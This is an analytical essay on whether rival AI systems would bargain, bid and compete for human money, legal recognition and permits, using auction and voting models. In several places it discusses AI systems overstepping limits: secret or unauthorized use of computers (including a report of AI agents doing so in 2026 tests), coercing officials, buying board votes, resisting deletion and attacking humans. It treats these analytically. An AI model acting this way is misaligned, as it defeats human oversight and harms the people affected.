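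Even a weak party can withhold what stronger ones want. *Kea, Nestor notabilis, achieve cooperation in dyads, triads, and tetrads*, a study of parrots, describes an experiment that Fruteau and colleagues ran with vervet monkeys. They trained low-ranking females to open food containers that no other monkey in their group had learned to open. Higher-ranking monkeys could take most of the food once a container was open, so the females refused to open one while any of them was near. Depending on the group, three, five or eight monkeys outranked the trained female, and all of them learned to wait about ten metres away, the highest-ranking first.

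The trained female was weaker than every monkey she kept waiting, but they got nothing without her. Her position depended on her being the only monkey in the group that the experimenters had trained. If they had trained a second, the dominant monkeys could have waited for whichever female was less cautious. The experiment shows that the weak can get better treatment by withholding something, but it isn't evidence that rivals would raise their offers, because the dominant monkeys did not bid against each other.

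### How much depends on the model's assumptions

Remark 9 gives the losing AI system an output of κθ, which is what it would produce alone with a whole unit of resources. Since the winner and the humans also divide a whole unit, the remark makes most sense if each AI system starts with its own resources. The remark also assumes that only one AI system can win. That is true of a building site or an exclusive contract, but less true of a law giving AI systems property rights, which a parliament can extend to all of them, or of medical records, which a hospital can sell twice.

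An AI system has no reason to outbid its rival if both can buy the same thing, so each would bargain with humans separately. If both systems had full bargaining power, each might pay 0.04 of its resources, which would give humans 0.08 in total and a payoff of 0.33. At θ = 0.5, one exclusive deal would give them 0.92. Humans may therefore do better by selling to only one system.

An exclusive deal helps one AI system pull ahead of the other, which could be dangerous, only if the bidding stops before the full price. In the example with θ = 0.5, both systems produce 50 at the full price. If the bidding stopped at a human share of 0.3, the winner would produce 70.

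The assumption about what the loser keeps is more important. Mohseni writes that competition "does not create demand for what humans supply." That is true if humans only help an AI system produce things, but it may be false if the winner can use human support against the loser. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) studies auctions in which a losing bidder suffers because someone else gets the object. For example, a country might want a weapon mainly to prevent a neighbour from having it.

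Suppose AI systems A and B both have κ = 100 and θ = 0.95, so either would produce 95 alone. Human help adds only 5, and ordinary bidding gives humans a share of 0.05. Now suppose the winner can also use human recognition to take markets or territory from the loser, cutting the loser's output to 75. Each system will then raise its bid until winning is also worth only 75, which gives humans a share of 0.25. The human payoff rises from 0.22 to 0.71, above the pre-AI baseline.

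So humans who add little to production might still earn a lot by taking sides. Jehiel and colleagues found that a seller in this position can also collect payments from losing bidders. If a sale would harm the losing bidders enough, the seller does best by selling to nobody and charging the bidders for that. Both AI systems might, for example, pay humans to stay neutral.

This makes the limit of 1 − θ less firm than it looks, but it would be risky to rely on this. In the example, A and B each end up with 75, but each would have had 95 if humans had not been involved. Both could gain by agreeing to ignore human recognition or by taking away humans' power to grant it. Human recognition would also have to matter in a conflict between AI systems, which is far from certain when humans add so little to those systems' output.

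The second part of Proposition 1 covers the case where humans instead threaten to do damage themselves if bargaining fails. If humans could destroy a fraction γ of an AI system's full output, the system would be willing to pay up to 1 − θ + γ. With capability κ = 100 and θ = 0.95, the power to destroy output worth 20 raises the limit from 0.05 to 0.25. If κ grows to 1,000 and humans can still destroy only 20, the limit falls to 0.07. Such a relationship is not mutualism, since the AI system would be better off without the humans.

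Treating humanity as a single seller also hides which people benefit. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, an elite of 5% of the population controls the computing that an AI system depends on. If the system cares about nobody, the elite stays above its baseline until θ reaches 0.92, while everyone else is below theirs at θ = 0.5. The gap comes from assuming that ordinary people have less bargaining power and more to lose from a breakdown. If they had the elite's advantages in both respects, they would still be above their baseline at θ = 0.5.

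Middlemen can have a similar effect. Wolitzky considers a good that passes along a chain of traders, where each buyer and seller split equally the value of passing it on. The original owner gets half of what the good is worth to the final buyer if there are no middlemen, a quarter if there is one, and an eighth if there are two. If patients own their records, and the records reach an AI system through a hospital and then a data broker, the patients would get an eighth of what the records are worth to the system. They might get nothing, because the hospital may not have to ask them.

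Mohseni takes θ as given, but AI systems could try to change it. A single AI system with full bargaining power pays humans 0.04 and produces 96 at any level of independence up to 0.96, so it has little reason to become more independent. Rivals have a strong reason to do so, because once they have bid the price up to 1 − θ, each ends up with an output of 100θ. Raising θ from 0.5 to 0.6 then raises a rival's output from 50 to 60.

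This works even if only A makes the effort. A would then stop bidding at 0.4, B would win at about that price, and both would produce 60. The human share would fall from 0.5 to 0.4 even though B still needed humans as much as before. So the more rival AI systems pay humans, the more the systems gain by building robots, power plants or institutions that replace humans.

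## Would AI systems compete for human money?

An AI system could want money without caring about wealth, because almost any goal takes resources and people sell many of them. A system that wanted to prove theorems could rent chips. One that wanted to cover a desert with solar panels could buy the land, order the panels and, until it had robots, hire people to install them. The sums can be large. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to *The finances of AI*, a collection of estimates from the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI also estimates that Anthropic, which develops the AI system Claude, spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. An AI system that wanted that much computing power for its own purposes, and couldn't simply take it, would have to earn or raise the money.

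### What a payment buys

Suppose AI system A has its own bank account, and a patient pays it $50 for a month of medical advice. A spends $20 running the chips that serve the patient and the other $30 renting more chips from a data-centre company for its own project. The company pays its electricity supplier, staff and shareholders, who accept dollars because grocers and landlords do too.

People now have the dollars again, and A has hours of computing that somebody else would otherwise have used. A could buy those hours with the patient's money only because the data-centre company accepted it. If another AI system owned the data centre and wanted nothing that people sell, it would accept A's dollars only if it could pass them on to somebody who wanted what people sell. Human money would therefore lose its value to AI systems if they came to own the chips, power plants and factories and traded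 mainly with each other.

One person's dollars are as good as anyone else's, so a patient has nothing unique to withhold, unlike the town that alone could supply the site by the dam. The patient is protected instead by the possibility that a rival will offer the same advice for less.

A also doesn't have to get its dollars from patients. According to Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, raised $110 billion from investors in February 2026, when its customers were paying it about $20 billion a year. An AI system that could raise money on that scale might have more reason to impress investors than to please patients.

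### Do AI companies undercut each other?

In the summer of 2026, a handful of companies selling very capable AI undercut each other on price. This is evidence about how companies behave, not about how AI systems with goals of their own would behave.

In June OpenAI was considering large price cuts and expected Anthropic to do the same, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Entrepreneur's *A Price War Is Brewing Between OpenAI and Anthropic*. On 30 July OpenAI cut the price of its small model GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, to $0.20 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent and $1.20 per million generated. In August Anthropic dropped a planned price increase for its Sonnet 5 model, and on 22 September the two companies released cheaper models within hours of each other, according to Nolan (2026) in *What AI slowdown?*. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up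 to 80%*, calls the sequence tit-for-tat.

Both companies were also losing customers to cheaper Chinese models, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026). In one week of July, Chinese models handled 57% of the tokens that US firms used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models (Fortune, 2026). The delivery company DoorDash had moved some of its simpler coding work to the Chinese model Kimi. OpenRouter makes it easy to switch between models, so firms that use it probably switch more than most. Still, a company that loses customers this quickly has a strong reason to match its rivals' prices.

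### How fast have prices fallen?

The price of a given level of AI capability has fallen, but researchers disagree widely about how fast. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it was falling by a factor of 13 a year, so a task that cost $100 would cost about $8 a year later. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a factor of 5 to 10 a year, which would reduce the $100 to between $10 and $20. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a fall of about 40% a year, which would reduce it to about $60, with a 95% interval for the yearly fall of 10% to 59%.

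These studies measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the number of tokens a model used on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, by the lowest price anyone charged for them. Their main estimate covers only models that offered the best score for their price when they appeared. Across all models, the price fell roughly half as much. Zhu tracked the list price per token of every model on sale that had benchmark scores, and adjusted for capability. But even the price of Zhu's cheapest model above a fixed level of capability fell by only 37% or 57% a year, depending on the level, so the choice of models can't explain the whole gap between the studies. Gundlach and colleagues' data also cover an earlier period, from April 2024 to November 2025, while Zhu's run from January 2025 to July 2026.

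Zhu also found that companies rarely cut the price of a model they already sold, and those prices fell by about 7% a year. Nearly all of the gain to buyers came from better models released at similar prices, and two months in 2025 account for half of it. The adjusted price didn't fall from January to July 2026, though Zhu's data end just as the price war began. By August, customers' costs for the leading US models had fallen by almost a quarter since mid-July, according to an index cited in Realtid's *Priskrig mellan ChatGPT och Anthropic*.

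A lower price per token doesn't guarantee a lower bill, because newer models often use more tokens per task. Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen, but had too little data to test Epoch AI's estimate. Buyers who always want the best model have been paying more. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

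### Lower costs or more rivalry?

Prices can fall because a service costs less to supply or because sellers accept thinner margins. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the two by looking at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies rent out the same open-weight model, so none can charge much more than the model costs to run, and a fall in its price is probably due to better technology. Prices for closed models, which only their owners control, fell slightly faster, and the researchers attributed the difference to competition. They estimated that better algorithms alone cut prices by a factor of about 3 a year, considerably more than cheaper hardware or thinner margins did.

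Rivalry still matters to buyers, because it also affects how much of a cost saving reaches them. In the earlier example of medical advice, suppose the cost of supplying an hour falls from 20 to 10. A monopolist lowers its price from 60 to 55, passing on half of the saving. Two Cournot sellers lower theirs from 46.67 to 40, passing on two-thirds, and two Bertrand sellers pass on all of it. Gundlach and colleagues' method would attribute the whole Bertrand price cut to technology, although a monopolist's customers would have received only half of it.

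Efficiency gains and competition both contributed to the price cuts of 2026. The Indian Express' *OpenAI slashes prices for Luna and Terra AI models* reports that OpenAI partly attributed Luna's 80% cut to efficiency gains. OpenAI was also under pressure from Chinese rivals, and Woolf notes that without the cut Luna would have compared badly with a DeepSeek model on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost. Anthropic likewise said that its Opus 5.5 model needed less computing power to serve than the one before it. A monopolist could have kept more of these savings instead of passing them on to customers.

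### How much do users gain?

Economists can estimate the buyers' surplus by asking people how much money they would accept to give up a product. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked roughly 2,000 US users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a single amount, chosen at random for each person between $1 and $500. They used the answers to estimate how many users would refuse at each price. The average user would need $124.50. Multiplying that by 115 million users and twelve months gives a surplus of $172 billion a year.

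Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* updates the figure to $183 billion for July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier. The value per user fell slightly between March and July, so the latest growth came from new users. These estimates come from answers to a survey question, and people may behave differently when actually offered the money.

Users also vary widely around the average. Half would give up AI tools for a month for about $11, so a minority who value the tools very highly account for most of the total.

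In an earlier estimate for 2024, Collis compared a consumer surplus of $97 billion with about $7 billion in US revenue and concluded that users got around 93% of the gains. But revenue overstates the sellers' gain because it includes their costs. If the sellers lose money, users get more than the whole gain and investors make up the difference.

These figures measure what AI is worth to people at current prices, not how much of that value comes from rivalry, because the survey asked about losing every AI tool at once. A monopolist's customers get some surplus too, so finding the gain from competition would require knowing what users would get from a single seller. People in the survey who used several tools did not value AI significantly more than people who used one, which hints that rivalry could work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tools may be close substitutes for the average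 user.

Only a quarter of the people surveyed had a paid subscription. So people can currently benefit from competition between AI companies without paying any of them, as long as the companies have a reason to offer their services for free.

### Cheap now, expensive later

One possible reason is that a rival will struggle to win over today's users later. Suppose a year of medical advice costs any AI system 20 to supply. After a year with A, a patient would lose 30 in time and trouble by switching to its rival B. Even if B charges only 20, A can charge almost 50 in the second year and make a profit of almost 30.

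A and B can both foresee this, so each will accept a loss of up to 30 in the first year to win the patient. If they compete as fiercely as Bertrand's sellers, the price falls to −10, meaning the patient gets free advice and a gift of 10. The patient then pays 50 in the second year, which repays the first-year discount. The total is 40, the cost of supplying two years of advice.

The repayment can also be larger or smaller than the loan. If sellers won't pay people to sign up, the first year is free and the patient pays 50 in total. If B shuts down after the first year, A no longer has to keep its price within 30 of B's. But if medical records become easy to move, A can charge no more than 20 in the second year. The patient then gets two years of advice for 10, and A's investors lose 30.

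Today's prices fit this pattern only in part. OpenAI's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, was about 33% in 2025, according to press reports that Dubach relays. The company still lost around $13.5 billion in the first half of that year. So its prices appear to have covered the cost of running its models but not its other costs, such as training new ones. TechNode (2026) reported that Chinese providers also earn estimated margins of 20% to 40% on the models they rent out, despite their low prices. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) claims that providers with spare capacity sell below marginal cost to gain market share. That may be true of free and introductory offers, but these margins suggest it isn't true in general.

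Businesses that buy access for their own software can also switch fairly easily. Woolf writes that programmers can often try a different model by changing a single setting. If a company can't expect a margin of 30 from such customers later, it has no reason to lose 30 on them now. That may be why Anthropic kept Sonnet 5's low introductory price instead of raising it as planned.

People who use chat assistants may be easier to keep as customers. In a survey reported in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026), nearly everyone had heard of both ChatGPT and Gemini, and more than three-quarters had heard of Claude, Copilot and Meta AI, but their choice of a main assistant was much more concentrated. Habit and saved conversations could explain this, but people may also prefer the assistant they use. If a company started charging its long-standing users much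 more than new ones, that would be stronger evidence that users find it hard to switch.

Cheap AI could also make people dependent on AI systems in general. Suppose a town closes its clinic because advice from A and B costs so little. While A and B keep undercutting each other, the town pays no more than before, even though reopening the clinic would be very expensive. If one of them leaves, or they collude, the town has no other provider to turn to. An AI system could have a reason to sell at a loss until the town reached that point, if it expected to recover the loss afterwards.

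### Who would the customers be?

The discussion so far has been about customers with incomes, and most people get theirs from work. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group summary of part of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes what might happen to those incomes in a multipolar scenario, where no single agent takes over the world. If cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly, regulation is light and property rights are secure, wages fall to about the price of the substitutes, which could be less than a person needs to live on. The owners of capital, such as machines, land and shares, receive all the income and become very rich, while everyone else depends on charity or redistribution.

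AI substitutes for human workers might be very cheap. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, estimates that the best current models do tasks for roughly 3% of what a human would cost. The estimate is for tasks long enough that models complete them only about half the time, so the models are not yet reliable replacements. But if an AI system could reliably do a $50-an-hour job for 3% of the cost, few employers would offer a person much more than $1.50 an hour.

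Suppose ten people each earn 100 a year in wages, and one of them also gets 200 from capital. Together they can spend 1,200, and the capital owner has a quarter of it. AI systems then push each person's wages down to 3 and raise the owner's capital income to 5,000. Total spending more than quadruples to 5,030, but the owner has over 99% of it and the other nine have 27 between them.

AI systems that want money would compete harder in this economy than before, because there is more money to win, but they would all be competing for one customer, the owner. The owner might get a third holiday home designed at cost, while a sick neighbour with an income of 3 couldn't buy medical advice that costs 20 to supply, however many sellers there were. The other nine people would probably stop getting even free introductory offers, since no seller could expect to earn anything from those people later.

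Not everyone expects wages to collapse. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in the reading-group summary, expects machines to make some people very rich, who will then employ others as something like personal servants. He thinks a doctor's work could shift toward being a therapist, friend and motivational coach. In the example, if the owner spent a fifth of their income on such services, the other nine would get about 111 each, more than they earned before. Their living would then depend on the owner continuing to prefer human company.

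Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could change society, suggests another way for money to reach people. AI needs other inputs to be useful, such as factories, physical labour, expert knowledge and trusted brands. If several AI companies sell similar products and undercut each other on price, most of the gain could go to whoever supplies those inputs, as in the glove game with AI as the plentiful glove. Workers could do well while their labour was scarce, but after that the gain would go to the owners of factories and brands.

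People can be customers without working, though. The reading-group summary also discusses a proposal for governments to buy every citizen a varied portfolio of shares at 18, with limits on how soon they can sell it. If the ten people in the example owned the capital equally, each would have 503 a year, and AI systems would have reason to compete for all of them. Redistribution through taxes could have the same effect.

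Owners also have to avoid spending their capital. If people own assets worth 100 that return 5% a year, they can spend 5 a year indefinitely. If they spend 8, the assets run out in about twenty years. If AI systems buy the assets, the systems also get the income from them, and the former owners have nothing left to spend.

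## Would AI systems compete for human recognition and permission?

People with nothing left to spend may still have votes, and their governments may still decide who can build a data centre or connect it to the grid. An AI system could therefore benefit from human support. Legal standing would let it own property and sue, and a permit would let it run its computers without anyone trying to shut them down. Officials who accepted its authority would follow its instructions without being forced. Support could also give it an advantage over a rival that had none.

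Recognition is only useful if people act on it. A law that lets AI system A own a warehouse helps A because a judge will order trespassers to leave and the police will enforce the order. If the police took their instructions from A's rival B, the law would help A very little.

### What permission is worth

Suppose a building full of computers is worth 100 to AI system A if A has permission to use it. A could also use the computers secretly, but people would sometimes notice and disconnect it, so secret use is worth only 60 on average. A will pay at most 40 for permission. If people got better at noticing, and secret use was worth only 10, A would pay up to 90. The price of permission therefore depends on enforcement and on what the permission allows. In 2026, AI agents used computer systems without authorization during tests, so AI systems can take access instead of buying it.

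Legal standing has substitutes too. An AI system that couldn't own a warehouse could ask a cooperative person to own one for it. The system would then pay at most that person's fee for legal standing, plus something to avoid the risk that the person keeps the warehouse.

### Rights that a legal system can grant

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), by a law professor and a philosopher, argues that legal systems should let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. Corporations already have these rights. An AI system is now the property of a company, which can take whatever the system earns and delete it at will. An AI system with goals of its own would therefore have little to lose by fighting back. Salib and Goldstein want to let it gain from trading with people, so that it would have something to lose.

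In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, an AI system needs computing power, which people own, and offers to invent a vaccine in exchange. Without an enforceable contract, neither side wants to deliver first. In their model, each side gets a payoff of 1 if there is no trade and 3 if both keep the bargain. A side that takes what it was promised and gives nothing back gets 5, and the other gets 0. If a court makes the cheat pay compensation and legal costs, cheating yields only 2, so both sides do better by keeping their word.

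With these numbers, enforceable contracts are worth 2 per deal to the AI system. If it expected to make a thousand such deals, it would give up almost 2,000 for the right to make them. But the people on the other side also gain 2 per deal, so they would lose as much as the AI system would if their government held out for better terms.

Salib and Goldstein propose that governments grant legal standing to any AI system capable enough to use it, preferably before such systems become dangerous. No AI system would then have to outbid a rival for it. Legal standing could still improve the bidding for other things by making promises easier to enforce. If A owns property and breaks its promise to provide a town with medical care, a court can give the town some of that property. Humans might therefore do better to give legal standing away and auction the dams and grid connections.

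Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AI systems should have political rights, but they point out that foreign companies and immigrants can make enforceable contracts without being able to vote. If AI systems could vote on who gets a permit, they would help grant the permits they were competing for. They could also copy themselves until they outnumbered human voters. Salib and Goldstein oppose an unrestricted right to reproduce partly because AI populations could grow so fast.

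Salib and Goldstein also make an exception for an AI system that could defeat humans with almost no losses and had nothing to gain from trading with them. Legal rights would not change how such a system behaved. They think it would have to be extremely powerful, but they accept that trade could stop being worthwhile before AI systems became that powerful, for example if they were short of the energy that people also need to survive.

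### Would AI systems need human judges?

*The Many Kings Problem* (2026), a working paper by an independent researcher, presents a more hopeful view of recognition. It argues that AI systems far more capable than humans would still be unable to agree on which of them has final authority, and that greater capability would lead to greater losses from such disputes. Humans could settle some of these disputes with comparatively little loss, as long as the AI systems could wait for human institutions to decide. The paper also argues that these divisions would prevent the AI systems from agreeing to act together against humans.

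Suppose AI systems A and B both claim a dam, and fighting over it would cost each of them 20. A human court's ruling would save them 40 in total if both obeyed it, so in principle humans could charge almost 40 for it. The court would not need an army if A and B each expected the other to obey. But A and B could also toss a coin, share the dam's output or ask a third AI system to decide. If one of these options costs 2 and works equally well, humans can't charge more than about 2.

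Human judges would need some advantage over other ways of settling disputes between AI systems, and they might have one because their courts already exist and they may have no stake in the outcome. They would no longer be impartial if they sold rulings to the higher bidder, but they could charge for impartial rulings instead. AI systems might also settle disputes by treaty, without a judge, as human governments have settled many of theirs.

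The claim about collective action also offers less protection than it seems to. A could seize a town's dam without B's agreement, as long as B did not intervene. Two AI systems that disagree about everything else could still both decide not to defend each other's victims.

### Auctions in which losing hurts

An AI system may want a permit mainly to keep a rival from getting it. Suppose AI systems A and B are bidding for the permit to run a country's payment system. The permit is worth 10 to whichever system gets it, and the other would lose 30 in business. If A expects B to get the permit otherwise, A will pay up to 40 to gain 10 and avoid losing 30. So will B, which pushes the price to about 40. The winner then pays about 40 for a permit worth 10, so both systems end up about 30 worse off than before.

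Humans get 40 for a permit that is worth only 10 to its holder. They could collect even more by selling to nobody, using a set of offers that Jehiel and colleagues worked out. In the example, humans ask A and B to pay 29 each to keep the permit off the market. If only one of them takes part, humans sell that one the permit for 9. If neither does, nobody gets the permit and nobody pays. The table shows what happens to A.

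| | B takes part | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes part** | A loses 29 | A gains 1 |
| **A refuses** | A loses 30 | A gains and loses nothing |

A and B each do better by taking part, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both refused. Humans collect a total of 58 and issue no permit. They could collect close to 60 by asking each system for almost 30.

The additional 20 is the loss that humans prevent by not selling. If they sold, one AI system would gain 10 and the other would lose 30, so the two would lose 20 between them. Humans can charge for preventing that loss. If the losing system lost only 4, humans would earn 14 from a sale and at most 8 from selling to nobody, so they would sell.

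Humans can also collect more money when there are more rivals. If three AI systems would each lose 30 if one of the others got the permit, humans could collect almost 90 for not issuing it, while an ordinary auction would still raise about 40.

Jehiel and colleagues had in mind the case of Ukraine, which inherited 176 intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union broke up. Russia and the United States had no use for the missiles but feared that other countries would acquire them. Ukraine agreed to dismantle them, and in 1994 it received $350 million in American economic aid, another $350 million towards the dismantling and a further $200 million. Russia was thought to have cancelled about $900 million of Ukrainian debt. The case fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because Ukraine might have given up the missiles for less. One estimate put the cost of maintaining a working arsenal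 at over $5 billion a year.

### When the threat fails

A and B will pay to keep the permit off the market only if they believe humans would otherwise issue it. Suppose issuing it would also do 25 of damage to humans. If A refuses to pay, humans can carry out their threat only by selling B the permit for 9 and suffering the damage. That would leave them 16 worse off, so A might reasonably bet that they won't do it.

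A also has to trust humans after it has paid, because once they have collected 29 from each AI system, they could hold an ordinary auction for the same permit and collect another 40. Lu's *When and how to dismantle nuclear weapons* finds that a seller may do best by destroying an unsold item, or by threatening to destroy it. This suits missiles better than permits, because a parliament that abolishes a permit can usually restore it the next year.

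The model also assumes that buyers can't use force against the seller. If A would pay 40 for a permit, it would also spend up to 40 to get it by threatening or replacing the officials who issue it. Fear of losing makes the permit more valuable to A, but it also gives A more reason to coerce those officials.

A and B could agree to refuse together. Jehiel and colleagues found that such a pact fails if its members can't pay each other, because each gains by leaving it. Rivals who can pay each other can usually find a deal that makes them all better off, but a seller who anticipates the deal can design offers that tempt some of them to break it.

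Bidders can also keep prices down without a formal agreement. Klemperer (2002) describes a German auction of rights to radio spectrum, which phone companies need. T-Mobil interpreted its rival Mannesmann's opening bid as an offer to divide the spectrum between them. The auction ended after two rounds, and each company got half of the blocks at the same low price. Governments may therefore get less for permits that two rivals can easily split.

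With three or more AI systems, some may leave the bidding to others. Jehiel and Moldovanu (1996), in *Strategic nonparticipation*, found that some bidders do best by staying out of the sale, even though this doesn't protect them from the harm they suffer if a rival wins. Suppose a permit is worth 35 to B and 10 to A or C, and that A and C would each lose 30 if B got it. Either A or C could outbid B by paying slightly more than 35, but would then lose slightly more than 25. Each would rather let the other pay. If both stay out, B gets the permit for almost nothing.

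### Bidding for a political decision

A parliament often has more options than giving a permit to A or to B. In 1986 the economists B. Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston published a model in which each bidder offers a separate payment for every possible decision. The decision-maker then chooses the decision it values most, counting both the payments and its own preferences.

Suppose a parliament has spare electricity to allocate between two AI systems, A and B. The whole supply is worth 60 to either system, and half is worth 40. Each offers 40 for the whole supply or 20 for half. Parliament gets 40 whether it splits the supply or gives it all to one system, so it is willing to split it. A and B then each get a net benefit of 20. Neither can gain by offering less, because parliament would then give the whole supply to the other. Both therefore pay something, even though there is enough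 electricity for each to have a share.

If parliament refused to consider a split, one AI system would pay almost 60 for the whole supply. That would bring in more money but waste some of the benefit, since the supply is worth 80 when split in half between AI systems and only 60 when one system gets all of it.

In 1994 the economists Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman used this approach to study industries that lobby for tariffs. The government in their model wants the lobbies' money but also cares somewhat about the public. Suppose that supplying the power costs households 100 in higher bills, whichever AI system gets it, and that legislators count this as a loss of only 40. The 40 that A and B pay is just enough to win the legislators' approval. A and B gain 20 each, the legislators break even and households lose 100.

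If the households could bid as a group, they would offer up to 100 to stop the plan, more than the 80 that the power is worth to A and B. But millions of households would struggle to organise such a bid. Rival AI systems could therefore compete hard for a political decision and still leave most people worse off. Much depends on who receives the payment and whether it funds public clinics or legislators' personal spending.

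### Why voters may sell for almost nothing

A bidder may not have to pay much to sway a group that decides by vote. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) showed that an outsider can sometimes control a group's decision at no cost if they can pay a different amount for votes that turn out to be decisive. An earlier version (Dal Bó, 2004) gives the example of a property developer who wants to buy a green area owned by three neighbours. All three would hate the result, but the sale goes through if two of them vote for it.

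Suppose each neighbour would lose 30 if the sale went ahead. The developer offers each of them 1 for voting yes, plus another 30 if that vote is decisive. A neighbour whose vote isn't decisive gains 1 by voting yes, and one whose vote is decisive loses 30 from the sale but receives 31. Voting yes is better in either case, so all three do it. No single vote is then decisive, so the developer pays 3 in total for a decision that costs the neighbours 90.

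An AI system could make the same offer to a planning board. The board members would sell their votes cheaply because each vote is nearly worthless alone and most of the damage from the combined votes falls on other people. Towns, by contrast, sell cheaply when they undercut each other to supply the same thing.

A bidder doesn't always need to know which votes are decisive. In an example from *Buying voters* (2024), a proposal would cost each of three committee members somewhere between 0 and 1, and the bidder offers them all the same flat bribe. If the bribe is above 8/27, or about 0.30, every member accepts it. They may all accept a smaller bribe too, because a member who expects the others to vote yes has no reason to refuse the money.

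Rivalry helps here because, as Dal Bó notes, control at no cost disappears when several outsiders make offers. But such control can survive if entering the bidding costs even a little. B might stay out because it would expect the bidding to use up any gain from winning, leaving nothing to cover the cost of entry. The board might then keep selling cheaply to A even though a rival existed.

Voters also have ways to protect themselves. They can agree to vote as a group, which political parties help them do. A secret ballot makes it hard for a bidder to check who voted yes and reward them. Dal Bó finds that secrecy works best when voters care mainly about the outcome, as in a general election. In a legislature, public voting may work better, because constituents can punish a member who sells their vote. Neither arrangement stops an AI system from winning approval by persuasion instead of payment.

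### Permission granted once, or renewed

Suppose a permit is worth 10 a year to both A and B, and both will need it for ten years. If A and B can foresee this and always keep their promises, a town can expect about 100 in total, ignoring interest, whether it sells the permit once or renews it every year. Renewal makes a difference when the winner might break its promises.

Say A wins the permit by promising the town medical care that costs A 9 a year. A could stop providing care and still keep a permanent permit, but it would lose a one-year permit after a year without care. However, A makes a profit of only 1 a year from the permit when it keeps its promise. If it cheats in the first year, it saves 9 and gives up a profit of 1 in each of the nine remaining years, so it loses nothing overall.

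If the permit lasts only a month, A saves 0.75 by skipping a month of care but gives up almost 10 in later profits. Monthly renewal therefore works much better than annual renewal in this example. Frequent renewal matters most when bidding is fierce, because a winner that has bid away most of its profit has little to lose by cheating.

Salib and Goldstein favour small, repeated deals for a similar reason. People give an AI system one unit of computing power in return for one vaccine, then another unit for another vaccine. In their model, each side gains 3 from every round of trade and could gain 5,000 from a successful surprise attack, so after 1,667 rounds each has gained more from trade than it would have from the attack. Cooperation also requires that neither side knows which round will be the last. If they knew, both would have a reason to cheat in that round, and therefore in the one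 before it.

These numbers leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally only increase the number of rounds needed, but this is true only if both sides are very patient. If each round is worth 0.1% less than the one before, all future rounds together are worth 3,000, and the total gain from trade never reaches the gain from attacking. This matters less if people and AI systems trade thousands of times a day, because hardly anyone would value a trade 0.1% less for coming a few seconds later.

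Renewal keeps the bidding competitive only if the loser can still bid next time. If A uses its permit to ruin B, the town will have only one bidder at the next renewal. If B survives but switching to it would be expensive, A can keep the permit with a somewhat worse offer.

Very short permits can discourage investment. If a building costs 40 and earns 10 a year, A won't build it with a one-month permit unless it expects the town to keep renewing. The town could own the building and rent it out by the month, but it would then have to raise the 40.

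Some kinds of permission are much easier to renew than others. A utility can sell power by the month and disconnect a customer that stops paying, but Ukraine could destroy its missiles only once. Jehiel and colleagues also mention an agreement in which China promised not to sell certain missiles to Arab countries and the United States lifted an embargo on satellite exports to China. Either side could go back on that agreement, so each still had a reason to keep it.

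Legal standing is probably closer to a one-time grant. Salib and Goldstein suggest making it conditional on duties, such as recording how an AI system uses its computing power and not improving its own abilities without human oversight. They address the worry that rights could create a "point of no return", but expect that people would unite to withdraw those rights if AI systems did something terrifying. That may be true after a violent attack, but competition for human support requires people to withdraw permission for much smaller reasons, such as a rival offering better medical care, and few parliaments would repeal a property law for that.

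The default also matters. If a permit expires unless a board votes to renew it, A has to win every vote, and B gets a regular chance to make a better offer. If the permit is permanent, A only has to stop the board from cancelling it, which A can do on a board of three by buying two votes.

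## Can humans tell which AI system is offering them more?

A town that renews a permit every month can replace a bad holder only if it knows the holder is bad. Offers from AI systems that know more than the buyer are harder to compare than two bags of flour, especially when the buyer relies on the same systems for advice. If a town asks AI system A whether A's medical care is good, A has a stake in the answer.

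A's rival B also has a stake in what the town concludes, but it would gain from a different conclusion, so it has a reason to mention whatever A left out. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under one main condition, someone who consults several untrustworthy AI systems can do almost as well as she would with a single system that completely shared her goals.

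### Biases that cancel out

In the model, a user has to choose an action, and the best choice depends on facts she doesn't know. Several AI systems know more about those facts than she does. Each has its own goal, which assigns a score to every combination of action and facts, and talks to the user to steer her choice toward that goal.

The condition concerns the mix of goals on the market. There must be some weighted average of the AI systems' goals that comes close to the user's own goal:

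|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

Here a is the action, y stands for the facts, U₁ to Uₖ are the AI systems' scores and u is the user's score. The weights w are nonnegative and add up to 1, c is any constant, and ε is the largest error allowed for any action and any facts. The weights have to exist, but the user doesn't need to know them.

Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a doctor who consults medical AI models built by drug companies. Suppose there are two companies, and each model's goal assigns 10 points to a cure and 15 to a sale of its own company's drug. Each drug cures half of the patients, and the doctor can't tell which half. The average of the two goals is the patient's health plus a constant 7.5, whichever drug the doctor prescribes. The condition therefore holds exactly, even though both goals give more weight to a sale than to a cure.

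Now suppose the doctor has been giving everyone drug A. The table shows the average score per patient and what would happen if the doctor learned which patients need which drug.

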